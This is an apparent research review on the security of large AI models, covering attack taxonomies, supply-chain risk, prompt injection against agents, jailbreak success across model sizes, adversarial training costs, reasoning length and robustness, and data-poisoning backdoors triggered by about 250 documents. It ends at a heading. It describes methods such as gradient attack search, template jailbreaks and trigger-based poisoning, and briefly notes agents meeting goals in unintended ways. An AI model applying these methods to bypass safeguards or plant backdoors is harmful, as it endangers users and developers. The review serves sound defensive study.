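# Security of Large AI Models and the Case for Automated Defences

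## What makes a large general-purpose model different to defend?

A large AI model is a neural network with billions of parameters or more, trained on a very large dataset and usable for many tasks. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on such models, and the same model may both translate a letter and write a program. Programmers don't write the rules for its behaviour. Instead, training adjusts the parameters, also called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples in the dataset. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The security of these models covers deliberate attacks on them, deliberate misuse of them, and what developers and users can do about both.

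Researchers often call large general-purpose models foundation models. A group of more than 100 people at Stanford introduced the term in 2021 (Schneider, *Foundation models in brief*, 2022). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats generality as the defining trait of these models, which are not built for a single job and which others adapt to their own needs. Such models also spread fast. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in under three months, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in one month.

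### From web pages to tools

Building a model starts with pretraining, in which the developer collects text, and often images, from across the web and trains the model on a task that needs no human labels. Schneider gives the example of BERT, an early language model. Software removes a few words from each sentence, the model predicts them, and its predictions are checked against the removed words. Chat models mostly train on a similar task, predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. At sufficient scale, the model also learns translation, some arithmetic and many other skills that the developer didn't specifically train it to do.

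A pretrained model continues text. To make it a usable assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical sequence. People first write good answers for the model to imitate. Then people compare several of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

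The model receives a prompt in ordinary language. A company that builds a product on the model usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types. Many products also search a document store or the web and add the results to the prompt, so that the answer can draw on recent or private material. Some products also let the model use tools. Software around the model reads part of the output as a command, runs a search or sends an email, and puts the result back into the prompt for the next step. A model that takes actions in this way is called an agent.

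Instructions, documents and tool results reach the model as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

### Attackers, their goals and their points of entry

Security usually means protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) applies these three properties to models. Confidentiality means that people can't get information they have no right to, integrity means that information isn't changed without authorisation, and availability means that the intended users can access the system promptly.

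The threat in each case is an adversary. A chatbot that invents a court case has failed, but nobody attacked it, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy. This distinction matters in practice. Suppose one input in a million makes a model reveal a password. Among ordinary users this is a rare accident, and an average error rate describes it well. But an attacker who finds the input will send it every time, so a defender has to care about the worst case, which the average error rate barely reflects.

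What an attacker might want was one of the questions before a working group at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models*, report the group's discussions, which used ChatGPT as the example. They list six objectives:

- stealing the model, which may be cheaper than training one
- denying service to other users
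- extracting private data from the training set
- slanting the model's answers across the board
- wearing down its quality through the feedback it learns from
- forcing chosen answers to chosen questions

Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker wants to use the model's abilities for a purpose the developer has prohibited. That goal rarely arises for narrow software such as a spam filter, which has no abilities an attacker would want to use.

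Several terms recur in this report. Data poisoning is the placing of material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A jailbreak is an input that gets a user help the developer has ruled out. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities, which lets a rival copy much of a model without access to its weights.

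| Point of entry | What the attacker controls | Typical attack | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Some of the web pages that the developer collects | Data poisoning, sometimes to plant a backdoor | Until someone repairs or retrains the model |
| Fine-tuning and feedback | Example answers, ratings, user conversations | Poisoning of a smaller dataset | Until someone repairs or retrains the model |
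| Distribution | A published model or software package | A model with a backdoor, or a file with malicious code | As long as anyone uses the copy |
| Use, by the user | The prompt | Jailbreak, extraction of data, distillation, inputs that waste computation | Mostly one session, though stolen material stays stolen |
| Use, by a third party | Documents, web pages, tool descriptions | Prompt injection | One session for a chatbot, possibly far longer for an agent |

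### A spam filter and a general assistant

Large general-purpose models differ from narrow ones in how little of them a defender can check. Narrow models have security problems too. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers found poisoning attacks on software that recognises computer worms in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008.

Nobody has a complete definition of correct behaviour for a general assistant, as they do for a spam filter. A spam filter should put spam in one folder and everything else in another, so anyone can label a thousand emails, run the filter over them and count the mistakes. With a general assistant, the same explanation of how fraudsters word their emails can be a good answer for a bank's training department and a bad one for a fraudster. Debar and colleagues observe that users range from children to professionals, in settings from education to healthcare, and that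 organisations often deploy the model off the shelf even though each setting has its own security needs. The defender has to rely on policies in ordinary language, example answers and judges who will disagree about the hard cases.

The assistant also differs from the filter in its range of outputs and in how it uses its input. Both accept more possible inputs than anyone could test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different messages of 100 tokens. But the filter has only two possible outputs, so an attacker who beats it only gets an email into the wrong folder. It uses the text of an email only as evidence for classifying it, so nothing in the email can give it a new task. The assistant's output may be an essay, a program or an instruction to a payment system, and its input can change its task, because people want it to take on new tasks from text.

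Debar and colleagues doubt that a model's usefulness can be separated from its weakness. They argue that it is hard to build a model that interprets whatever a user supplies and is also immune to manipulation through the same input. They reason similarly about backdoors. A model that can learn a great many tasks can also learn one that an attacker has chosen, and a backdoor "may be just yet another task". They argue from plausibility and present such trade-offs as a risk. Their argument explains why flexibility gives attackers an opening, but experiments are needed to determine how large that opening is and whether better training narrows it.

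The training data for a large model is also too big for people to check by reading it. An email filter may learn from some tens of thousands of emails, which a team could read. For a large model, Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that 520 billion parameters require about 11 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading without stopping would need some 60,000 years. Software can filter the data, but finding the poisoned items in such a large collection may be very difficult. The developer also may not have a fixed copy of the data. Public datasets often consist of links to other people's servers, so anyone who buys a lapsed domain can choose what it serves the next time the dataset is downloaded.

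Attackers can also read most of this material and tailor their additions to exploit topics it covers thinly. Debar and colleagues still expected the volume of data to keep an attacker's share too small to damage the model in general, though large enough for a targeted change. Later experiments, cited by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, weaken that reassurance because the number of poisoned documents mattered rather than their share of the data.

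### One base model under many products

A team that distrusts its spam filter can retrain it, perhaps overnight, but pretraining a large model is far more expensive. Schneider reports an estimate of millions of dollars even for GPT-3, a model from 2020. New AI products therefore become adjustments of a few models, trained on a few datasets by a few organisations, which Schneider calls homogenisation. This divides the industry into providers, who pretrain models, and adapters, who fine-tune them or simply write prompts.

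Jia and colleagues compare the pretrained model to an operating system and conclude that a security flaw in it is a single point of failure for everything built on top. They had some evidence from BadEncoder, a 2021 attack in which Jia, Gong and a co-author built a backdoor into a model that turns images into numerical features. Classifiers built on this model inherited the backdoor, and existing classifier defences were insufficient against it. This laboratory demonstration on image models of that period does not show that language models pass on flaws equally well. However, Vassilev and colleagues cite later work in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted through a customer's own fine-tuning, and other work in which they persisted through additional safety training. Developers who adapt a pretrained model therefore cannot count on the adaptation to remove backdoors.

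The single-point-of-failure argument leaves out an advantage of sharing a model. A provider that hosts its model can fix a flaw once, and every product that calls the model receives the fix. With a few hundred separately trained models, each owner would have to find and fix the flaw alone. The advantage shrinks when a developer publishes the weights, because the developer cannot update other people's copies. Zhang and colleagues add that refusals are not robust in such copies, and cite a case in which removing the safety training cost less than $200. The provider's terms of service and usage logs also do not cover these copies.

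A large general-purpose model is now the product of a supply chain that includes data collectors, people who rate answers, the pretraining company, one or more firms that fine-tune the model, the hosts of model files, and the makers of the software that connects these parts. The buyer's questions, as Debar and colleagues put them, are where the pretrained model originated, what fine-tuning it has undergone, on which data, and who supplied the data. If these questions go unanswered, a search for weaknesses in the final product starts without much of the information it needs.

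Some of these links fail in familiar ways, which is the best reason not to treat AI security as a wholly new subject. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, an August 2023 post by Martin R for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives examples. In December 2022 someone uploaded malicious files to a public software index under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, and many users installed them by mistake. Pickle, a common format for saving models, lets a file run arbitrary code when a user loads it. Established practices, such as using trusted sources and checking file signatures, could have prevented many of these incidents.

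The older practice protects the file better than it protects against what the model has learned. A safer file format stops code in the file from running, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it does nothing about a model whose weights encode malicious behaviour. People can often audit open-source code line by line. Vassilev and colleagues warn that there may be no equivalent for weights, because the planted behaviour is spread across numbers that no one can read as instructions. A valid signature on the file proves who published it, but not how the model will behave.

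### What agents have changed

The Dagstuhl analysis and the ten problems of Jia, Liu and Gong are old by the standards of this field, and their gaps show how the subject has changed. Six of the ten problems, which date from 2021, concern confidentiality. Four of the six involve the training data: tracing whether a developer used someone's data without permission, inferring whether a given record was in the training set, reconstructing records, and inferring sensitive attributes. The other two are stealing a model's design settings and stealing its weights. Three problems concern integrity, and Jia and colleagues sort them by phase. Poisoning happens during training, evasion alters an input so that the finished model gives a wrong output, and a backdoor requires both tampering with training and altering an input. The single availability problem is an attack that makes training or running the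 model take more computation than it should.

The earlier map omits jailbreaks and prompt injection because the models it covered mainly supplied features to a classifier, which takes no instructions. Debar and colleagues, who had ChatGPT as an example, added prompts, user feedback and retrieved documents to the map, but the model they considered still mostly answered questions.

Agents act on a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues describe three things that change as a result: how an attacker reaches the model, how much the system does by itself, and how far the damage spreads. In the early attacks on chatbots, a user typed something into the model and got one bad output. To attack an agent, someone may only need to write a web page or a tool description. The agent then carries out several steps on its user's files and accounts, with permissions it already has. Debar and colleagues had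 distinguished training attacks, which damage a model permanently, from attacks in use, whose effects end with the session. This distinction still holds for the model's weights, but not for the systems an agent acts on, because a deleted file stays deleted after the session ends.

The number of connections between models and tools has grown quickly. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking the two that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, had more than 10,000 public servers by December 2025. The protocol had no authentication until March 2025. A tool's description often enters the model's context as ordinary text, where it can steer the model. Conventional software would instead check a fixed, typed interface outside that context. Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for systems that take an input and return an output do not fully transfer to systems that act.

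NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools, possibly with little or no human oversight. It sets aside faults that agents share with other programs, such as errors in login or memory handling, and names three kinds of risk that come from the model. The first is adversarial data that reaches the model in training or in use. The second is a backdoor that someone has deliberately placed in the model. The third is an uncompromised model that itself endangers security, for example by meeting the letter of its goal in a way that nobody intended. The third case involves no attacker, so the taxonomies' firm distinction between attack and accident becomes harder to maintain once a model has permissions it can misuse.

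On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately, and invited comments until December 18. The draft's abstract, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), still classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as older work did. The field has not yet settled on a single taxonomy. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the best-known ones, including an earlier NIST taxonomy, as covering only parts of the problem, though Cisco is a vendor and was offering its own framework.

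### The four jobs of automated defence

In automated defence, software carries out detection, testing, repair or response without a person deciding each case. Older papers already outline much of this work. Jia and colleagues divide defences into prevention, detection and recovery. Debar and colleagues ask how fast defenders could detect a backdoor, and whether they could repair the model without retraining it from scratch. The work can be divided into four jobs.

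*Detecting* means noticing an attack. A detector is an automatic check that flags inputs, outputs, internal activity or accounts as likely attacks. No complete specification of good behaviour exists, so a detector has to work from examples and approximations, and it can both miss attacks and flag harmless cases. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and lowering that rate usually means missing more attacks.

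*Searching for weaknesses* means attacking one's own system before an attacker does. In automated red teaming, software (usually another model) generates candidate attacks, and a judge (often also a model) decides which ones succeeded. There are 10^470 possible short messages, so the search can only test a sample of them. If it finds nothing, that is stronger evidence about what the search can find than about whether the model is secure.

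*Repairing* means changing the system so that a known attack fails next time. One way is adversarial training, which trains the model further on attacks that succeeded against it. Another would be to remove the influence of poisoned data without repeating all of pretraining. A repair can also leave the weights unchanged. Martin R suggests adding a layer of fixed rules on top of the model that prevents damaging actions whatever the prompt. Repairing a shared base model affects every product built on it at once, whether the repair is good or bad.

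*Responding* means acting on an attack that is under way or has just succeeded. Software can withhold an answer, suspend an account, cut off an agent's access to a tool or reverse what the agent did. In its January request, NIST asked how far methods for reversing an agent's actions ("undoes, rollbacks, or negations") have come in practice. Some actions can be reversed, such as a change to a file that has a backup, but an email sent outside the organisation cannot be recalled.

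## Are bigger models harder to attack?

Larger models usually follow instructions better, which may help them keep to their developer's rules even when an attacker argues against those rules. But they also have more abilities worth misusing, and they pick up patterns from their input more readily, which helps an attacker who supplies the patterns.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collected published results and found both tendencies. When attackers filled a long prompt with examples of misbehaviour, larger models needed fewer examples before they joined in. Models trained on human feedback, however, became harder for people to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, jailbreak success had no relation to size. (For poisoned training data, Canale lists a study in which larger models were more susceptible.)

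Some of this disagreement disappears once one separates three questions:

- **Success at a fixed attack.** If an attacker makes the same effort against a small model and a large one, which fails more often?
- **Cost to the attacker.** How much computing does it take to reach a given success rate?
- **Cost to the defender.** How much computing does it take to push the success rate below a given level?

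A larger model can look much better on one of these measures and hardly better on another.

### The same attack at different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) covered the widest range of model sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used Pythia, a family of open research models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers, for example to decide whether an email is spam or a film review is favourable. Success is easy to define for a classifier. An attack succeeds if adding a few tokens to a text that the model had labelled correctly makes the model label it wrongly. The strongest of the three attacks, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), needs a copy of the model's weights. It uses gradients, the same signals that guide training, to search for a short string that pushes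 the model towards a wrong answer.

The results depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed, with smaller differences between sizes.

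The one clear trend appeared when Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful questions. Each larger model resisted better than the next smaller one. These versions had gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from the same amount of it. The older result on human feedback fits this explanation, because size helped only the models trained with it.

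If safety training matters this much, a comparison across developers will mostly reflect differences in training. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compares seven open models from five companies. Each model received 250 harmful requests, 50 of them plain and 200 disguised in one of four ways, such as role play or encoded text.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Success, all requests | Success, plain requests |
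|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 3 | 30.8% | 4% |
| Mistral | 7 | 62.0% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 29.2% | 4% |
| Llama-3 | 8 | 17.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 18.4% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 26.0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 20.0% | 0% |

The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did far worse than the 3-billion-parameter Llama. It also answered nearly half of the plain requests, so its score mostly reflects how seldom it refuses anything. Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but seven models are too few to establish that. Larger models tended to do better, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success (p = 0.12). With seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the study could easily miss a fairly strong effect.

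The success rates are also unreliable. They count partial answers as successes, and the judge, Phi-4, rated only 2.6% of all responses as fully harmful. Phi-4 was also one of the seven models under test, and nobody had validated its ratings against human labels. A cruder judge, which looked for stock refusal phrases, gave Llama-3.1 a success rate of 40.8% instead of 18.4%. Much of that gap came from refusals it missed because they contained curly apostrophes.

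Reward models score a chat model's answers during its training, and in one study attacks succeeded more often on the larger ones. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested three published reward models from one series. They inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted a success if the score went up. The attack rarely worked on any of the models, but its success rate rose with size, from 0.46% at 1 billion parameters to 0.56% at 3 billion and 2.01% at 8 billion.

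The same three models ranked differently under other attacks, in which Tamber and colleagues edited bad answers to make them outscore good ones. Simple edits to letters and words succeeded in 86% of cases at 1 billion parameters, 57% at 3 billion and 84% at 8 billion. These figures can't isolate the effect of size, because there was only one model per size and the largest was built on a different generation of Llama from the other two. They do show that a larger, more accurate reward model isn't necessarily more robust.

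### The fitted line for image models

The most regular trend comes from vision. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They averaged the success rates of six kinds of altered image and fitted a line:

attack success rate (in %) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

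Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the predicted attack success rate by about 13 percentage points, for example from 34% for a model with 100 million parameters to 21% for one with a billion. The larger models in the sample had usually been trained on more images too, which could explain some of the effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in parameters still lowered the predicted rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in training images lowered it by only half a point.

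The line describes the sample and shouldn't be extended far beyond it. It reaches an attack success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters, which is unrealistic. Some models also fall far from the line. Attacks on DINOv2-G, which has 1.1 billion parameters and a carefully selected training set, succeeded 10.3% of the time, about half the rate the line predicts for its size.

More importantly, no adversary in these tests searched for the change that would fool a particular model. The alterations included random colour shifts, geometric masks, blurring and other corruption, and artistic renderings of the same objects. The line therefore measures how well models cope with strange images, and it makes sense that a model that understands images better copes better. GCG, by contrast, runs a new search against each model, so a larger model faces an attack fitted to its own weaknesses. This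 difference probably explains much of why the vision results look so much more orderly than the language results.

Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. They do cite earlier experiments with such attacks on small images, where robustness rose with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90% accuracy.

### What the attack costs

The success rate of a fixed attack also depends on how much effort the tester puts into it. Tamber and colleagues trained a document-search model to resist small text edits and then attacked it with two search budgets. The attack succeeded 9% of the time with the smaller budget, which would have made the defence look successful, but 78% of the time with the larger one.

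Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore measured effort directly in *Risk Under Pressure* by counting the arithmetic operations in each attack, including those of any helper model and of the judge that checked the answers. They ran three attacks against the chat versions of Qwen2.5 at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests and up to ten attempts at each. The effort figures in the table are the trillions of operations per request needed to succeed on half of the requests.

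| Attack | Success within ten attempts (0.5B / 3B / 7B) | Cost of 50% success (0.5B / 3B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (GCG) | 99% / 81% / 73% | 20.0 / 173.7 / 399.7 |
| Rewriting by another model | 99% / 97% / 97% | 15.5 / 33.9 / 38.9 |
| Ready-made templates | 99% / 98% / 94% | 8.2 / 13.4 / 22.8 |

The largest model was about 15 times the size of the smallest. Attacking it took 20 times the resources with GCG, but only 2.8 times with the template attack. Attackers can choose their method, so the template attack, which needs fewer resources, matters more for security. It still succeeded on 94% of the requests against the largest model.

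Larger models take more compute to attack partly because they take more compute to run. One pass through the 7-billion-parameter version takes about 15 times as many operations. Howe and colleagues saw the same effect in their classifiers. Larger Pythia models took more search steps to defeat, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps, and only the compute per step increased. The extra compute deters attackers who have to run the model themselves. Attackers who query a hosted model pay whatever the provider charges, and the provider runs the model.

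An attacker can also save compute by searching for attack strings on a small model and reusing them on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and tried them on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The strings succeeded on 15% of the requests. The success rate soon levelled off and never came near 50%.

Training made a larger difference than size in these experiments. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Templates succeeded on 50% of the requests after the model learned from example answers, on 67% after it was trained on preferences, and on 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A developer who releases only the final version may therefore release one that is easier to attack than an earlier version. None of the attacks adapted to a specific defence, so a determined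 attacker might need less effort than these figures suggest.

### What the defence costs

Adversarial training gives the most direct measure of how much computing a defender needs. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the latest version of a classifier using 200 examples, added the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. On several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but they used more computing in total because each round required more.

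Whether that makes large models cheaper or dearer to defend depends on what one compares the cost with. Canale compares it with the cost of building the model, and writes the effort needed to meet a fixed safety target as

B(N) = a × N^α

where N is the number of parameters, a is a constant and α is the exponent to be measured. All Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining cost is proportional to N. If α equals 1, the defence always takes the same share of the pretraining cost. Below 1 the share shrinks as models grow, and above 1 it rises.

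Canale measured α by reanalysing Howe and colleagues' published data for eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered the method and the decision rule before examining any outcome, so the results could not influence the choice of analysis. The reanalysis uses data from the same experiment, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

Defence compute here means all the computing spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacked examples, until GCG with 128 search steps per text succeeds at most 10% of the time. To rule out a lucky measurement, the success rate must also stay within that limit at the next evaluated checkpoint. Accuracy on clean texts must remain within two percentage points of its starting value, which excludes models that become robust by losing their accuracy on clean texts.

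On the spam task, all 16 training runs met the target. The exponent was 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The defence used about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and about 0.03% for the largest.

Larger models learned the defence from fewer examples. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each training example takes very roughly 340 times as much computing. But the number of examples needed fell as N^−0.42, where N is the number of parameters, so the largest model needed about a twelfth as many. The computing needed for the defence therefore rose around thirtyfold, while the computing for pretraining rose 340-fold. Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models take more computing to defend and Canale's finding that they take less are both correct, because the first refers to total computing and the second to defence as a share of pretraining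 computing.

Changing the target to 5% gave an exponent of 0.58, and changing it to 20% gave 0.47. The exponent was 0.35 for film reviews and 0.40 for a password-matching task, both low enough under Canale's rule to conclude that scale helps. The word-length task gave 0.49, but the interval was too wide to draw a conclusion.

The training schedule is a more serious problem. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the attack used in training grew stronger throughout each schedule. Small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which plausibly inflated their training compute and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest sizes shared one schedule, and their exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. This does not suggest that the schedule created the result, but the interval is very wide and the models are tiny.

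The exponent might also rise with size. Canale proves that if the total cost is a sum of several power laws, a fit on small models underestimates the exponent at larger sizes, because the fastest-growing term eventually dominates. The Pythia data curve slightly upward, though not significantly (p = 0.06). Canale makes no claim about today's leading models, and an experiment on spam classifiers with at most 2.6 billion parameters would provide little support for one.

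All of this assumes that the defender trains against the right attack. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against random strings instead, no model of any size met Canale's target against GCG. Larger models did generalise better to small changes in the attack. After training on strings at the end of a text, they resisted strings placed slightly earlier, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning.

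### If both sides spend more

For each size of Pythia, Howe and colleagues also calculated how much compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate on spam as the defender trained for longer. At every size, when the defender doubled the training compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to maintain that rate. If model size stays fixed and both sides keep doubling their compute, the attacker therefore gains an advantage.

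However, larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and a proof for a simplified setting also shows that extra capacity helps. If that shift continued, a sufficiently large model would eventually take more resources to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation, and none of these studies observed it.

This graph fits Canale's more hopeful exponent. Canale holds the attack at 128 search steps while the model grows, whereas Howe and colleagues hold the model fixed while both budgets grow. Canale's setup matches a defender who buys a larger model and faces the same attack. If the defender keeps the same model in service for years while attackers gain computing power, the setup used by Howe and colleagues is closer.

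A defender spends compute on adversarial training once, and the training applies to every later attack on that model, while GCG in these experiments had to start again for each text. This favours the defender unless attackers can reuse their adversarial strings.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Developers can also use more computing power when the model runs. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this makes two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They varied the amount of reasoning and did no adversarial training for these tasks.

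Longer reasoning made the model much harder to attack on tasks with a clear right answer. The tests included arithmetic problems with planted text that pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and web pages containing planted instructions. In most settings, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning grew longer. Occasionally it rose first, when the attacker wanted something that took work, such as seven times the correct answer, because the model couldn't carry out the attack with very little reasoning.

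Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels. Doubling the number of attempts is a real gain but not a great obstacle to attackers, and the developer pays for the longer reasoning on every request, including harmless ones.

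The results were weakest for requests for harmful information. More reasoning helped against a fixed set of known jailbreaks, but when another model could rephrase a request up to 25 times, the attack succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues put this down to unclear rules. More reasoning helps a model apply the rules it has, but once a request was rephrased to remove the stated bad intention, answering it often no longer clearly broke them, even though the answer was still relevant to the original request.

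Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the models think less, which left o1-mini in particular more vulnerable, though a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, more robust, but only while the reasoning stays hidden. When attackers could see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because a longer text has more places where forbidden material can appear. Hiding the steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers may extract them, and a model that calls tools while it reasons can act on a bad step before it reaches an answer.

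*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra computing during reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. This would explain why the benefit varies between models. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, so models that are already robust gain the most from longer reasoning. Less robust models also gained, but only when the experimenters weakened the attack, which kept the input closer to ordinary data. If the hypothesis is right, developers who rely on longer reasoning instead of adversarial training would benefit least from it.

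## How many malicious documents does it take to corrupt a model?

Until late 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data in experiments usually gave the attacker a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. They assumed that clean data dilute the poison. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text, so if a model trains on a million clean documents for every malicious one, the clean ones should dominate. Larger models also train on more text, and a common rule of thumb, named after the Chinchilla model, is 20 tokens per parameter. If the attacker needs a fixed percentage, the number of malicious documents has to grow with the dataset, and the largest models should be the hardest to poison.

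### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the model and its dataset. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. They ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

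The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, because the text was visibly degraded by that point. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

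The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table gives the number of documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
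| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the poison's share of the data fell about 22-fold and the backdoor worked just as well.

A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo what the model learned from the poison. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may make up for whatever dilution remains. General damage to a model follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data without aiming at any trigger, and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an unpoisoned twin. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law,

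Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Here the share does matter, presumably because the corrupted text and the clean text pull the same predictions in different directions. A larger dataset therefore gives some protection against an attacker who wants to make a model worse overall, but much less against one who wants a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues also tested a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on. When they put many poisoned documents in the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because it requires a certain number of separate updates to the model.

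### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and they often come from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. A given number of poisoned examples succeeded about as often in a dataset of 100,000 examples as in one of 1,000.

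They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. They fitted this formula to the results:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. For the success rate to stay the same, 0.9^β × ln(n/2) has to stay the same. If n rises a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same range, so this one shouldn't be stretched to much larger datasets.

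The number also depends on the training settings. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained with larger learning steps, 20 poisoned examples were enough for 80% success, compared with 90 for the smallest steps. The order of the examples mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the Llama backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

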